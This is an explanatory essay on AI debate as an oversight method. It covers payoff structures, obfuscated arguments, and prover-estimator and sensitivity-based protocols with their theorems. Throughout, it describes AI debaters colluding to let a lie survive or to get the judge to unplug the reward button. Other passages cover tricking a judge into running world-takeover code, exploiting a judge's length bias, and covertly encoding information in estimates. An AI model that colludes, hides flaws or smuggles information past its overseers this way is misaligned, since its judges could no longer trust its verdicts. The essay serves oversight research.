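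The payoffs in these experiments did not always add up to one. Kenton and colleagues deducted reward from Bob if his critique went over a word limit, and Alice did not receive what he lost. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The limit fixed this but made subtle errors harder for Bob to explain. If a flaw takes 300 words to explain, he may do better to nitpick something simpler. So departing from strictly opposed payoffs helped here, though it caused a milder version of the problem in Kovařík's example.

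### When "winning" means something else

Kovařík assumes that both debaters want to win. A commenter on his post objected that training may not produce that goal. When the judge picks a winner during training, a finger comes near a button, the button moves and electricity flows in a wire, and these events always happen together. One model might learn to want the finger near the button, and the other to want no electricity in the wire. These goals conflict as long as the button works normally, but both models get what they want if they persuade the judge to unplug the button before pressing it.

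Even if both models care about the same kind of event, their goals may conflict only within the debate. In another of the commenter's examples, each model wants a high voltage in its own wire, and the judge has a switch that sends a one-volt pulse to one of the two wires. The models could cooperate to persuade the judge to pull out both wires and attach them to a high-voltage supply.

Kovařík agreed that this problem is important but replied that it also arises with a single AI system. Developers have to solve it by confining the system, ensuring that it doesn't want such things, or using one too weak to bring them about. The post had assumed that problems like this were already solved, and the reply doesn't show how to solve them.

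Debaters with different beliefs can make a similar deal. If one model is sure a physical constant is 123 and the other is sure it is 124, they could build a third AI that measures the constant and presses the button only if it is 123, and each would expect to win. Kovařík relied on the debaters being copies of each other to rule out most such deals.

He then separated three problems that a working debate system has to solve:

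- **A.** The debaters use words to get a human to pick them as the winner, and want nothing else.
- **B.** Given A, they do this by convincing the human that their answer is better. They do not work together to get the human to reward both, and if one tries to brainwash the human, the other is able and willing to stop it.
- **C.** Given A and B, they convince people only of things that are safe and useful.

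People who discuss debate often concentrate on C, but Kovařík argues that sharing rewards breaks B. Developers may rely on the second debater to help with B and C. In his view, they have already made a mistake if they need it for A, for example to block radio signals the first debater is sending from its hardware.

Irving and colleagues imagined Alice carrying out a software hack after which both debaters win forever. Bob could win the current debate by telling the judge what she is doing. But if he cares about the next 100 debates and expects to win half of them, reporting the hack gets him 1 + 50 = 51 wins, while letting it happen gets him 101. If he cares only about the current debate, he gets one win either way, so reporting the hack loses him nothing. Irving and colleagues were uneasy about relying on Bob to report it. They would rather have debaters that stay honest throughout training,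 but a system that is safe only because its debaters are honest might not recover from a sudden large defection.

Debaters can also oppose each other over who wins without either caring what happens to the judge. In *The “AI Debate” Debate* (2020), Michael Cohen considers debaters who each want to trick the human into running code that takes over the world and then declares that debater the winner. Cohen compares them to two basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite sides. The balls would have to keep colliding above the hoop for neither player to score, so if the shot is not too hard, one ball will probably go in. Cohen proposes putting the human judge in a sealed room and ending the debate when the judge leaves. The code could then run only after the debate was over, so neither debater would gain from it.

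### A small shared interest with two debaters and with three

Sornwanee examines debaters who compete for a win but also share a small interest in the human getting the right answer. The debaters know the truth and choose their answers in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer. Otherwise, each presents evidence for its own answer and the human picks one of the answers. The win goes to one debater drawn at random from those who gave the chosen answer.

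Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the true one is slightly easier to argue for. The debaters, Alice and Bob, each value a win at 1 and the human being wrong at 0.01. Both would do best if they agreed on the false answer, since each would then expect 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51. But if Alice gives the false answer, Bob can give the true one, win the argument and get 1. Alice foresees this and gives the true answer, and Bob agrees because he would lose if he opposed her. In this setup, they would both lie only if each valued deceiving the human at more than half a win.

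Suppose a third debater, Carol, answers last, after Alice and Bob have given different answers. The truth is only slightly easier to argue for, so two debaters presenting evidence beat one, and Carol decides which side wins. She gets a half share of the win whichever side she joins, so the extra 0.01 makes her pick the false answer. Bob foresees this, so if Alice tells the truth, he gives the false answer and shares the win with Carol. Alice foresees that too, so all three give the false answer. Sornwanee proves that the same pattern holds for any even and any odd number of debaters, as long as the shared interest is small enough.

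This supports Kovařík's worry about shared interests but qualifies it. With three debaters, an arbitrarily small shared interest can make every answer false. With two, such a small interest does no harm, because Bob gains far more by exposing Alice's lie than he loses by it. In Kovařík's example, the shared interest does do harm because Bob's gain is so small. Speaking gains him 0.045 over silence under the draw rule, but the both-lose rule then takes away 0.05. The critic has reason to object only if its private gain from objecting exceeds its share of the joint loss.

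The result for three debaters depends on Carol having exactly the same chance of winning on either side. Suppose the human sided with a two-to-one majority 99% of the time when the majority was right and 95% of the time when it was wrong. Carol would expect about 0.495 from the true answer and 0.485 from the false one, so she would tell the truth. Sornwanee's debaters also can't attack each other's evidence, so the model doesn't directly test whether a shared penalty would stop Bob from pointing out a flaw.

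Sornwanee also considers the opposite case, in which the false answer is slightly easier to argue for and the debaters slightly prefer the human to be right. With two debaters, both give the false answer, because one who told the truth would lose to an opponent who lied. With three debaters, all tell the truth. A single debater whose answer the human had to accept would also tell the truth, since it would have no opponent to beat.

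## The case that opposed rewards are not enough when nobody can locate the flaw

Opposed rewards give Bob a reason to expose a flaw in Alice's argument, but they don't help him find it. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem at OpenAI when they had people play the debate game. They changed the rules and blocked several tricks that had let the dishonest debater win, but they found no fix for another. In that trick, the dishonest debater makes a long argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither can find the error.

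### Physics debates in front of lay judges

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the early debates in *Writeup* (2020). People who understood physics well debated, and people who knew much less judged. The debaters stood in for highly capable AI systems. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose problems need careful thought but little mathematics. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

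At first, the debaters exchanged messages of up to 350 characters in any form they liked. These debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention away from weak points. When one honest debater asked about ice of varying density, the opponent pretended not to know what that meant and asked a new question instead.

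So the researchers gave the debates a structure. In each round, each debater supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. One disputed objection became the topic of the next round, until the dispute was narrow enough to judge. Whoever won the last round won the debate. This made dodging harder, but the judge now saw each claim with little of its context, which gave the dishonest debater a new way to mislead.

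### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

Suppose Alice argues that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills out. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice plus the air inside it. If Bob disputes that the displacement increases, Alice says she meant the ice alone. If he disputes that water spills out, she says she meant the ice and the air. Her argument fails because each step holds under only one of these meanings, and not the same one.

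Barnes and colleagues fixed this with a rule they call cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Alice when she makes the claim, and Bob can later ask the copy what she meant. The copy isn't told which half of the argument Bob is attacking, so it can't choose the convenient reading. If it consistently answers "the ice alone", Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it consistently includes the air, he attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, he shows the judge the contradiction.

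Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debaters approximated the rule. If Alice's answer surprised Bob, they went back to the round where she made the claim, and Bob could change his later moves. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems where the proof of a yes answer may be exponentially long. This result still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

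Barnes and Christiano also stopped a dishonest debater from repeatedly steering the debate to irrelevant points. Under their later rules, a debater must give up a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next. Barnes explained in a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that an honest debater who knows where the flaw is can do this several times and regain all of those points by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who keeps attacking a sound argument never regains them. Like cross-examination, this rule works only if the honest debater knows which step is wrong.

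### An error that both debaters know is there

In an obfuscated argument, a few false steps lead to a false conclusion, and the argument is so long that a simple search is unlikely to find them. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. Bob, the debater challenging the argument, can honestly say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that it is prime. Bob knows this is false, because a primality test can show that a number has factors without finding them. The debate about Alice's argument might then go as follows, in a slightly simplified version of their example:

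1. A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. Alice divides the range up to the square root in two and claims that neither half contains a factor.
2. Bob knows that one of these claims is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number, and researchers have published no efficient way of doing that on ordinary computers.
3. Bob guesses a half, and Alice divides it again in the same way.
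4. After about 1,000 divisions, one candidate is left. The judge tries it, finds that it isn't a factor, and sides with Alice.

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could count the primes in each half himself. Here he has to guess at almost every split, and one wrong guess leaves him attacking a true claim.

Alice can do much the same in formal logic for any false claim *F*. She picks a statement *A* that both debaters think is about 50% likely, and argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. In logic, "*P* implies *Q*" is false only when *P* is true and *Q* is false. Since *F* is false, her second step is false if *A* is true, and her first step is false if *A* is false. Bob knows that exactly one step is false but can't tell which without knowing whether *A* is true.

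Alice then defends each step in the same way. She uses a new uncertain statement, *B*, to support the first step and another, *C*, to support the second. This gives four steps, and exactly one is false in every case:

| If *A* is | and | then the only false step is |
|---|---|---|
| true | *C* is true | *C* implies (*A* implies *F*) |
| true | *C* is false | (*C* implies (*A* implies *F*)) implies (*A* implies *F*) |
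| false | *B* is true | *B* implies *A* |
| false | *B* is false | (*B* implies *A*) implies *A* |

Each further round doubles the number of steps but still leaves only one false. After 20 rounds there are about a million. Alice never has to write them all out, because she expands only the step that Bob picks. She makes only 20 moves to defend the lie, while Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the false step by guessing. Lying is far easier here than refuting the lie, the opposite of what Irving and colleagues hoped.

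### How common such arguments are

Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example to defeat debate, because a judge could probably see that a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a claim about the factors of a huge number, and so expect Alice to find any error in Bob's proof. They worry more about arguments in ordinary language. To build one, Alice looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should support her answer if the judge accepts it. She then defends the subclaim in the same way. Eventually she either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support her answer easily.

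This can happen without anyone deliberately constructing it. In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water further. Barnes was confident that, ignoring friction, they squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and should squirt further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't point to the mistake, despite knowing everything the dishonest debater knew.

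Barnes and Christiano report that they could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. But Barnes told Filan that they had not robustly shown this by experiment. They wrote a number of such arguments and judged from these that a practised debater could produce more, but they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes said that the general recipe might not work, and that the honest debaters might have done better with arguments from several independent lines of evidence. So the human debates are good evidence that obfuscation can happen, but weak evidence of how often it would.

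### Why simple judging rules fail

The judge has to decide what to do when Bob says an argument contains an error but can't show where it is. In the early human debates, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw. Under this rule, Alice wins with any obfuscated argument.

Under the opposite rule, the judge rejects any argument that Bob says is flawed somewhere. Bob can say this about every long argument, including sound ones, so honest debaters lose whenever their argument is too long for the judge to check in full. In the RSA debate, for example, the honest case rests on a proof that the primality test works, and Alice can claim to know that the proof contains an error she can't find.

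Checking a few steps at random helps very little. Suppose an argument has a million steps, and exactly one is false if the conclusion is false. A judge who starts with even odds and finds 1,000 random steps correct should be 50.03% confident in the conclusion. To have a 99% chance of finding the false step, the judge would have to check 990,000. As Barnes and Christiano point out, anyone who can check that much could have both debaters write out their arguments in full and skip the debate.

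If the judge instead distrusted all long arguments in which every step has to be right, they could end up distrusting honest arguments too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for comparison, they reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. If errors are independent, a judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 steps should be only 74% sure that all of them are right.

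Honest arguments can become this long because experts often rely on intuitions they can't easily explain. After years of solving similar problems, a physicist may see at once that an approach based on energy will work better than one based on forces. To justify this to a layperson, the physicist has to replace the intuition with many small steps, and may be no better than anyone else at finding an error among them. An AI model that has learned from patterns in data could be in the same position.

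This also limits a remedy that a reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed, in which the honest debater starts a second debate about whether the first argument is obfuscated. Bob's only evidence may be a feeling that Alice's approach makes the problem needlessly messy. He may well be right, but he can't break that feeling down into steps the judge can check.

A judge who accepts unrefuted arguments gives up the soundness half of the guarantee, because false claims can win, while rejecting them gives up completeness, because true claims can lose. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes said obfuscation had always been a completeness problem, since a judge can stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. That policy is reasonable if few important conclusions depend on such arguments, but Barnes and Christiano believed that many do.

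In theory, this problem greatly limits what debate can do. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. MA is a close relative of NP. In MA, a prover writes out a whole proof and a checker that can toss coins verifies it in polynomial time. Debate could still help with arguments too long for an unaided person, but the debaters would have to be able to search the whole argument for errors, unless the argument could contain a few and still be correct.

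### Many subclaims, one of them false

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a formal version of the problem. Alice breaks a claim *x* into subclaims *y*₁, …, *y*_q and states an answer to each. Exactly one of her answers is wrong, and finding it is computationally intractable for both debaters, even if the original question is easy. For example, anyone can test whether RSA-2048 is prime, but Alice has replaced that question with *q* hard questions about whether particular intervals contain a factor.

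If Alice splits each claim into *q* subclaims and repeats this for *d* levels, the argument ends in *q*^*d* subclaims, or a million if *q* is ten and *d* is six. Bob chooses one subclaim at each level, so if he knows nothing about where the error is, his chance of reaching it is 1/*q*^*d*.

More errors make Bob's task easier, but Alice can limit how much they help him. Barnes and colleagues consider a debate about a count over a large range. Both debaters know the true total and can count small ranges exactly, but they can only estimate the counts for ranges of intermediate size. If Alice overstates the total by eight, she can spread the excess evenly. After three halvings, the range under debate contains an excess of only one, which is too small for Bob's estimates to reveal. If the debate has 20 halvings, he then has to guess correctly 17 times in a row, which happens about once in 131,000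 debates.

An argument can also be fragile even if it doesn't need every subclaim to be true. In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a topic are correct and support it. Alice says that 50 meet this condition. If she is wrong about even one of them, she no longer has a majority, so Bob has to check all 50 to be sure.

Changing the debate rules cannot make Bob's search for the false subclaim substantially faster without some further assumption about how human judgment works. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a lower bound for debaters who can use human judgment only as a black box, asking it questions without knowing how it reaches its answers. If the sturdiest available breakdown of a claim still requires all *q* subclaims to be true at each of *d* levels, finding a false one with reasonable probability takes on the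 order of *q*^*d* queries. The bound also applies to prover-estimator debate, in which Bob only assigns probabilities to the subclaims, because no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can decide such a claim correctly with substantially less work.

### A critic who can't refute and one who won't

A judge who sees an unrefuted argument can't tell whether Bob was unable to refute it or chose not to. When the argument is obfuscated, Bob wants to expose the false step but can't find it, whereas in collusion he could expose it but prefers to let Alice win.

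| | Bob can find the false step | Bob can't find the false step |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob wants Alice to lose** | He exposes it and the lie fails | The lie survives |
| **Bob prefers to let Alice win** | He stays silent and the lie survives | The lie survives |

Changing the payoffs can give Bob a reason to expose a lie, but this defeats the lie only if he can find the flaw. In Kovařík's example, Bob already knew about the flaw, so replacing the shared penalty with a draw was enough to make him speak. But if Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the false step, the chance is the same whether a win is worth one point or a hundred. A larger reward might lead training to produce a critic that searches harder, which could help if the error is difficult to find, but not if no feasible search would find it.

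Developers can move Bob from the right column to the left only by changing what he can do or what Alice may argue. They can give him more computing time, or require Alice to use arguments that are short or robust enough for him to check. These changes don't help when a critic has already found the flaw and is hiding it.

The possibility of obfuscation also gives a colluding critic an excuse. Bob can say that he suspects an error somewhere but can't find it, which is what an honest critic would say about an obfuscated argument. Developers could test him by planting errors of known difficulty in arguments. If he reported the errors in a stranger's arguments but not similar ones in Alice's, they would have reason to suspect that he could find Alice's errors but chose not to report them.

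### Whether Bob would keep objecting

If training discourages attacks that never win, a debater who cannot find the flaw in an argument might start to look unwilling to attack it. Reinforcement learning makes a reply more likely when it earns more than the alternatives. If Bob loses whether he objects to an obfuscated argument or concedes, both replies earn the same, and training favors neither. This is an inference from how the rewards work, not an experimental result.

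Even a small penalty would then be enough to make Bob concede. Suppose he loses 0.01 points each time he chooses where the debate goes next, as under Barnes and Christiano's later rules. If he makes 20 choices, he gives up 0.2 points for a one-in-a-million chance of winning one point. A rule that discourages pointless attacks on sound arguments would also train him to stop attacking obfuscated ones.

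Bob's experience in other debates could have the opposite effect. If most flawed arguments contain errors he can find, he will often be rewarded for objecting, and he may keep objecting even when he can't find an error. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained attacked even correct answers, because it got no reward for accepting them. So Bob would probably keep objecting where there is no penalty for it. But if he objects to sound and obfuscated arguments alike, the judge can't use his objections to tell them apart.

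*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) gives a loosely related example of a debater learning little from its rewards. Guan and Hou trained small language models on a form of prover-estimator debate. The average reward for the debater in Alice's role stayed mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as before training. But the rewards were also noisy, the debater often broke claims down incoherently, and Guan and Hou didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

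If the judge accepts unrefuted arguments, Alice wins almost every time she uses obfuscation, so training should make it more common. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls obfuscation a likely outcome in some settings, because it emerged in the human debates without anyone planning it. Making Alice's and Bob's rewards more strongly opposed gives her more reason to find arguments that he can't refute.

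## Debate rules that do not require the critic to locate the flaw

If neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, a bigger prize for finding it won't help Bob, so researchers have changed his task. In the original game, he has to answer Alice's argument with the attack that defeats it. In later versions, he stops the debate at a step he thinks is wrong, estimates the probability that each of her claims is true, or picks one of her claims at random.

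### A new pair of debaters at every step

In an ordinary debate, Alice may lose if she admits at step 7 that she made a false statement at step 2, so she has to keep defending it. Irving and colleagues suggested giving each step its own pair of debaters, so that Alice₇ and Bob₇ make the seventh pair of statements. The judge reads all the statements and picks a winner for each pair, so each pair still plays a zero-sum game. Alice₇ gains nothing by defending a lie that Alice₂ told, and she can concede it if that is the most useful thing to say. Bob₇ wins by making a better statement than Alice₇, whether or not it defeats the original answer.

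This makes the judge's job harder. An amateur can see who won a game of Go but often can't say which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the whole game. The theory gets harder too. A computer can solve a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time from a full list of its payoffs, but games with more players belong to a class that probably contains much harder problems.

Using separate debaters removes the motive to defend a known lie, but it doesn't help anyone locate an error they can't already identify. In an obfuscated argument, Alice₇ could admit that an earlier step is wrong without knowing which one.

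### Stopping the debate at one step

In doubly-efficient debate, a protocol published by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, one debater, Alice, writes out an argument and the other, Bob, names one wrong step in it. In one version, Bob can stop Alice at any step. Because people may disagree with each other, Alice also states the probability that a person would answer yes at each step that depends on human judgment.

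Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one study out and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob stops the debate there, human raters judge only whether the study has such a flaw. Alice wins if about three quarters of them find one, and Bob wins if the share is too far from that. If Bob never stops the debate, Alice's conclusion stands.

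Bob still has to find the wrong step, but he can manage the search because Alice must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. This is a heavy requirement, since a coding agent, for example, would have to explain in advance why every piece of its program works, including the parts nobody would have questioned.

The judge also has to allow Alice a margin of error. If the final answer is no more sensitive than the individual human judgments behind it, the margin is 1/600. Checking one estimate that precisely would take about 20 million answers under the published rules. The theorem shows that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it is still far too large to be practical.

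Alice can exploit the margin by shifting each estimate slightly to convey information about an unrelated question, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes. Each step reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of steps, and Alice still wins. Bob has no reason to object because his payoff depends only on the verdict.

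### Giving odds instead of naming the false part

Prover-estimator debate drops the requirement that Alice write everything out. It also reverses who has to find a mistake. Bob estimates how likely her claims are to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out the rules, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A program draws yes or no with that probability. Alice gets a small opening payment if the draw matches her answer.
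2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The program draws one combination and works out whether the original claim would hold. On average, this shows how likely the claim is according to Bob's new estimates. If the result differs from his earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
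5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues on it from step 2, using the probability Bob has just implied for it.
6. At the bottom level, the judge answers the subclaim directly. The last payment compares this answer with Bob's probability.

Bob's payoff is always the opposite of Alice's. He loses when his estimates are inconsistent, or disagree with the judge, in a way that Alice can predict. If he is unsure which subclaim is false, he can say so without losing anything on average.

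### Twelve studies of a drug

Suppose there are twelve studies of a drug, and the claim is that most of them are sound and show that it works. Alice says eight do, and everyone agrees the other four do not. A majority is seven, so the claim fails if two of the eight are flawed. The claim is split only once, and the judge then examines a single study. The opening payment is 1/16, the payment after the split is a quarter of the difference between Bob's estimates, and the last payment is the full difference.

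| The eight studies | Bob's probability for the claim | For each of the eight | Opening payment | After the split | After the judge's check | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sound | 1 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| All sound | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All sound | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two flawed, nobody knows which | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, Bob says that exactly two of the eight studies are flawed and that every pair is equally likely to be the flawed one. This gives each study a 75% chance of being sound. If all eight are in fact sound, Alice picks any of them and says that 75% is too low. The judge finds the study sound, and she gains 0.25.

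If two are flawed, the same move gains Alice 0.25 three times in four and loses her 0.75 one time in four, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Alice therefore gains 0.0625 by telling the truth and nothing by lying, even though Bob never finds out which studies are flawed.

The first three rows show why Bob shouldn't call a true claim false. If he is honest, he loses only 0.0625. If he says the claim is false but then admits that the studies are sound, he contradicts himself and loses 0.25. If he keeps lying until the judge checks, he only has to be off by a quarter on each study, but the last payment counts four times as much, so he again loses 0.25. Payments grow from round to round so that Bob can't reduce his loss by spreading a large error over many subclaims.

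The last row also assumes that Alice doesn't know more than Bob. If she secretly knew which two studies were flawed, she could pick one of them, say that 75% was too high, and gain 0.75, twelve times what she earns by telling the truth. The theorem rules this out by letting Bob consult Alice's strategy, so he can lower his estimate for any study she would attack this way. In an online discussion, one of the protocol's designers explained that the debaters should be similar models and that Bob may need to see Alice's reasoning or context.

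### What the theorem promises

The guarantee depends on a condition called stability. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most probability *ε* of being wrong. A breakdown is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion then has at most probability *ρε* of being wrong, however the errors are related. For the twelve studies, *ρ* is 4. If each of the eight has a one-in-four chance of being flawed, and exactly two are always flawed, the conclusion is certain to be wrong. The first version of the main theorem contained an error because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

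For a debate with *d* levels of splitting, the theorem has two halves:

- **Completeness.** If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her breakdown is *ρ*-stable, she can earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average by being honest, however much computing power Bob has.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to that same amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a margin that he can shrink by computing more.

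With the twelve studies, if Alice answers 80% of such questions correctly, she could earn at most 0.05 plus the margin. Soundness holds even if an argument isn't stable, so Alice can't gain by choosing a fragile one.

However, the protocol can also fail true claims. Suppose Alice has a valid proof with 1,000 steps, all of which are needed. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that exactly one step is wrong, with every step equally likely. His probabilities are consistent, and whichever step Alice picks, his probability for it is off by only 0.001. With the payments from the example, she earns 0.001 for a valid proof and zero for an obfuscated one. Both are well below the 0.0625 that a stable argument would earn her, so the protocol treats both as failures.

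Alice must also commit to a strategy before Bob chooses his best response. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. Bob needs to go second because the proof constructs his strategy by playing Alice's strategy against itself many times. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore recommends updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice.

In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of the questions, where *ε* is now a chosen error level. This guarantee requires that she can give a stable breakdown that she can answer for all but a fraction *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of the questions. To guarantee 95% accuracy in the example, she can lack such a breakdown for at most one question in 1,600. With five levels of splitting, the limit is about one in 410,000.

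The theorem is also of little help in finding a good Bob. The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists, but constructs it with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), since he has to give a probability for every combination of subclaims. For 12 subclaims, this factor is about 69 billion. Bob's effort is therefore comparable to Alice's only if she splits each claim into very few parts.

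In principle, developers could tell whether training had worked by checking Alice's average payoff, which should approach the honest level. Guan and Hou's training runs would fail this test because Alice's rewards were mostly negative.

### Whether this avoids obfuscation

When the protocol was first announced, Barnes praised the formal work but thought the word "avoiding" in the title was misleading. Barnes also thought the result should do little to change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

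Another participant asked why, since if obfuscation threatens only completeness, a proof that lying doesn't pay should be important news to most people who had worried about the problem. The participant also wondered whether Barnes thought that proving only that a good Bob exists was too weak to be useful. Barnes, who had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, replied that the new protocol didn't solve the original examples.

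The RSA-2048 example supports Barnes. The honest proof about the primality test and the dishonest claims about factors both fail if a single part is false, so neither argument is stable and the protocol can't separate them by their form. The debaters could tell them apart, because they can quickly check any lemma in the primality proof but can't quickly find a factor. Barnes hoped for a protocol that would use this difference.

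Still, prover-estimator debate improves on a judge who rejects every long argument, because it accepts long arguments that are stable. It also needs fairly few training debates. With five levels of 12 subclaims and a *ρ* of 4, a useful difference between honesty and lying would appear after on the order of 1,000 debates. If Bob guessed which subclaim to challenge, it would take about 250,000.

The usefulness of prover-estimator debate depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. These provably exist whenever there is enough independent evidence for the truth, but a judge may not be able to tell whether evidence is independent. For example, a judge may not know that twelve studies relied on the same faulty instrument and so amount to one piece of evidence. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims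 and debating only the other subclaims.

One participant in the discussion suggested testing debaters on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It isn't clear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

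### Checking a claim at random

The October 2026 protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* works for the same class of stable problems but doesn't ask Bob for probabilities. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. If the conclusion depends too heavily on a few subclaims, Bob shows this and wins immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, according to a rule, and the debate continues on it. At the bottom level, Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer, and Bob wins if not.

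The rule comes from fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more. If reversing all the answers in a set of subclaims would change the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition, and it equals the smallest *ρ* for which the breakdown is stable. Bob then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

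In the drug example, Alice's majority fails only if at least two of her eight supporting studies are flawed. Bob can therefore give each of the eight a weight of one half and the other four a weight of zero, for a total of 4. He picks each of the eight with probability 1/8, so if Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a flawed study.

Over *d* levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. If *ρ* is 4 and there are five levels, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 debates would give him a 99% chance of catching the false claim at least once. If Alice can find stable breakdowns and the judge makes no mistakes, she never loses when she is honest, so a single loss is enough to reject her claim.

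*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes following these rules as a dominant strategy for each debater, meaning it is best whatever the other does. If the claim is true, an honest Alice beats every Bob. If it is false, a Bob who follows the rules in enough debates will almost certainly beat every Alice. Following the rules is not strictly dominant for Bob in a single debate, because he would do better to pick a flawed study directly if he knew of one. In the repeated version, he would gain almost nothing by doing so.

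Bob works out his probabilities from the subclaims and answers Alice has already given, using a rule that works whatever her strategy, so he doesn't need to predict what she will do. In prover-estimator debate, his estimates have to suit her particular strategy, and he may have to relearn them whenever she changes it. The new guarantee also covers each question separately, whereas the earlier one holds only on average over many questions. The designers expect these properties to make training more stable but have not yet tested this.

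Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on Alice's answers; he doesn't need to know which of them are true. Someone still has to agree beforehand that, say, a majority of sound studies would settle the question.

As in the prime-counting debate, rejecting a claim after a single loss works only if the judge never errs. If the judge wrongly rules against an honest Alice once in 1,000 checks, and the errors are independent, she has less than a 1% chance of getting through 4,700 debates without a loss. This problem does not arise in the theorem because the judge's answers are correct by definition.

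### Why Bob can't check much less

The lower bound for black-box human judgment also applies to debates about stable claims, as the drug example shows. The eight studies can be divided into four pairs. A lie about only one study in a pair would not overturn Alice's majority, but a lie about both would. If a checker can examine only one study, then however it chooses, it will examine at least one pair no more than a quarter of the time, and Alice can hide her lie in that pair.

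She can do the same at every level, and each level cuts the checker's chance of finding the lie by a factor of *ρ*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that, if no more stable breakdown is available, a checker needs at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*^*d* queries to be right with probability at least 1 − *ε*. With *ρ* = 4, five levels (*d* = 5) and a 90% target, this is about 820 queries. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and works closely with the judge. The new protocol needs about *ρ*^*d* queries to find a lie with reasonable probability, so it is close to the best possible.

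Designers could avoid this limit only by relaxing an assumption, for example by finding a way to use knowledge Bob already has, or by learning something about how human judgment works instead of treating it as a black box.

### Where the payoffs still have to be opposed

All of these protocols, like the standard models of debate that Lechner and colleagues describe, assume that Bob wants Alice to lose. In doubly-efficient debate, a Bob who wants to help Alice can just never stop her. In prover-estimator debate, he can assign probability 1 to her false claim and to every subclaim she says is true. If she then says that his estimates are about right, she collects only the opening payment. An honest answer would earn her the same payoff, so developers who use the payoff to judge whether training has worked would see nothing wrong.

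These rules make it easier for Bob to oppose Alice, but they give him little reward for doing so. If he helps her instead, he loses only the opening reward of 1/16 in the drug example. With five levels, he loses only 1/4,096, while the reward in the last round can be as high as 1. Kovařík worried about shared rewards that outweigh a critic's gain from speaking up, and here a very small shared reward would be enough to do that.

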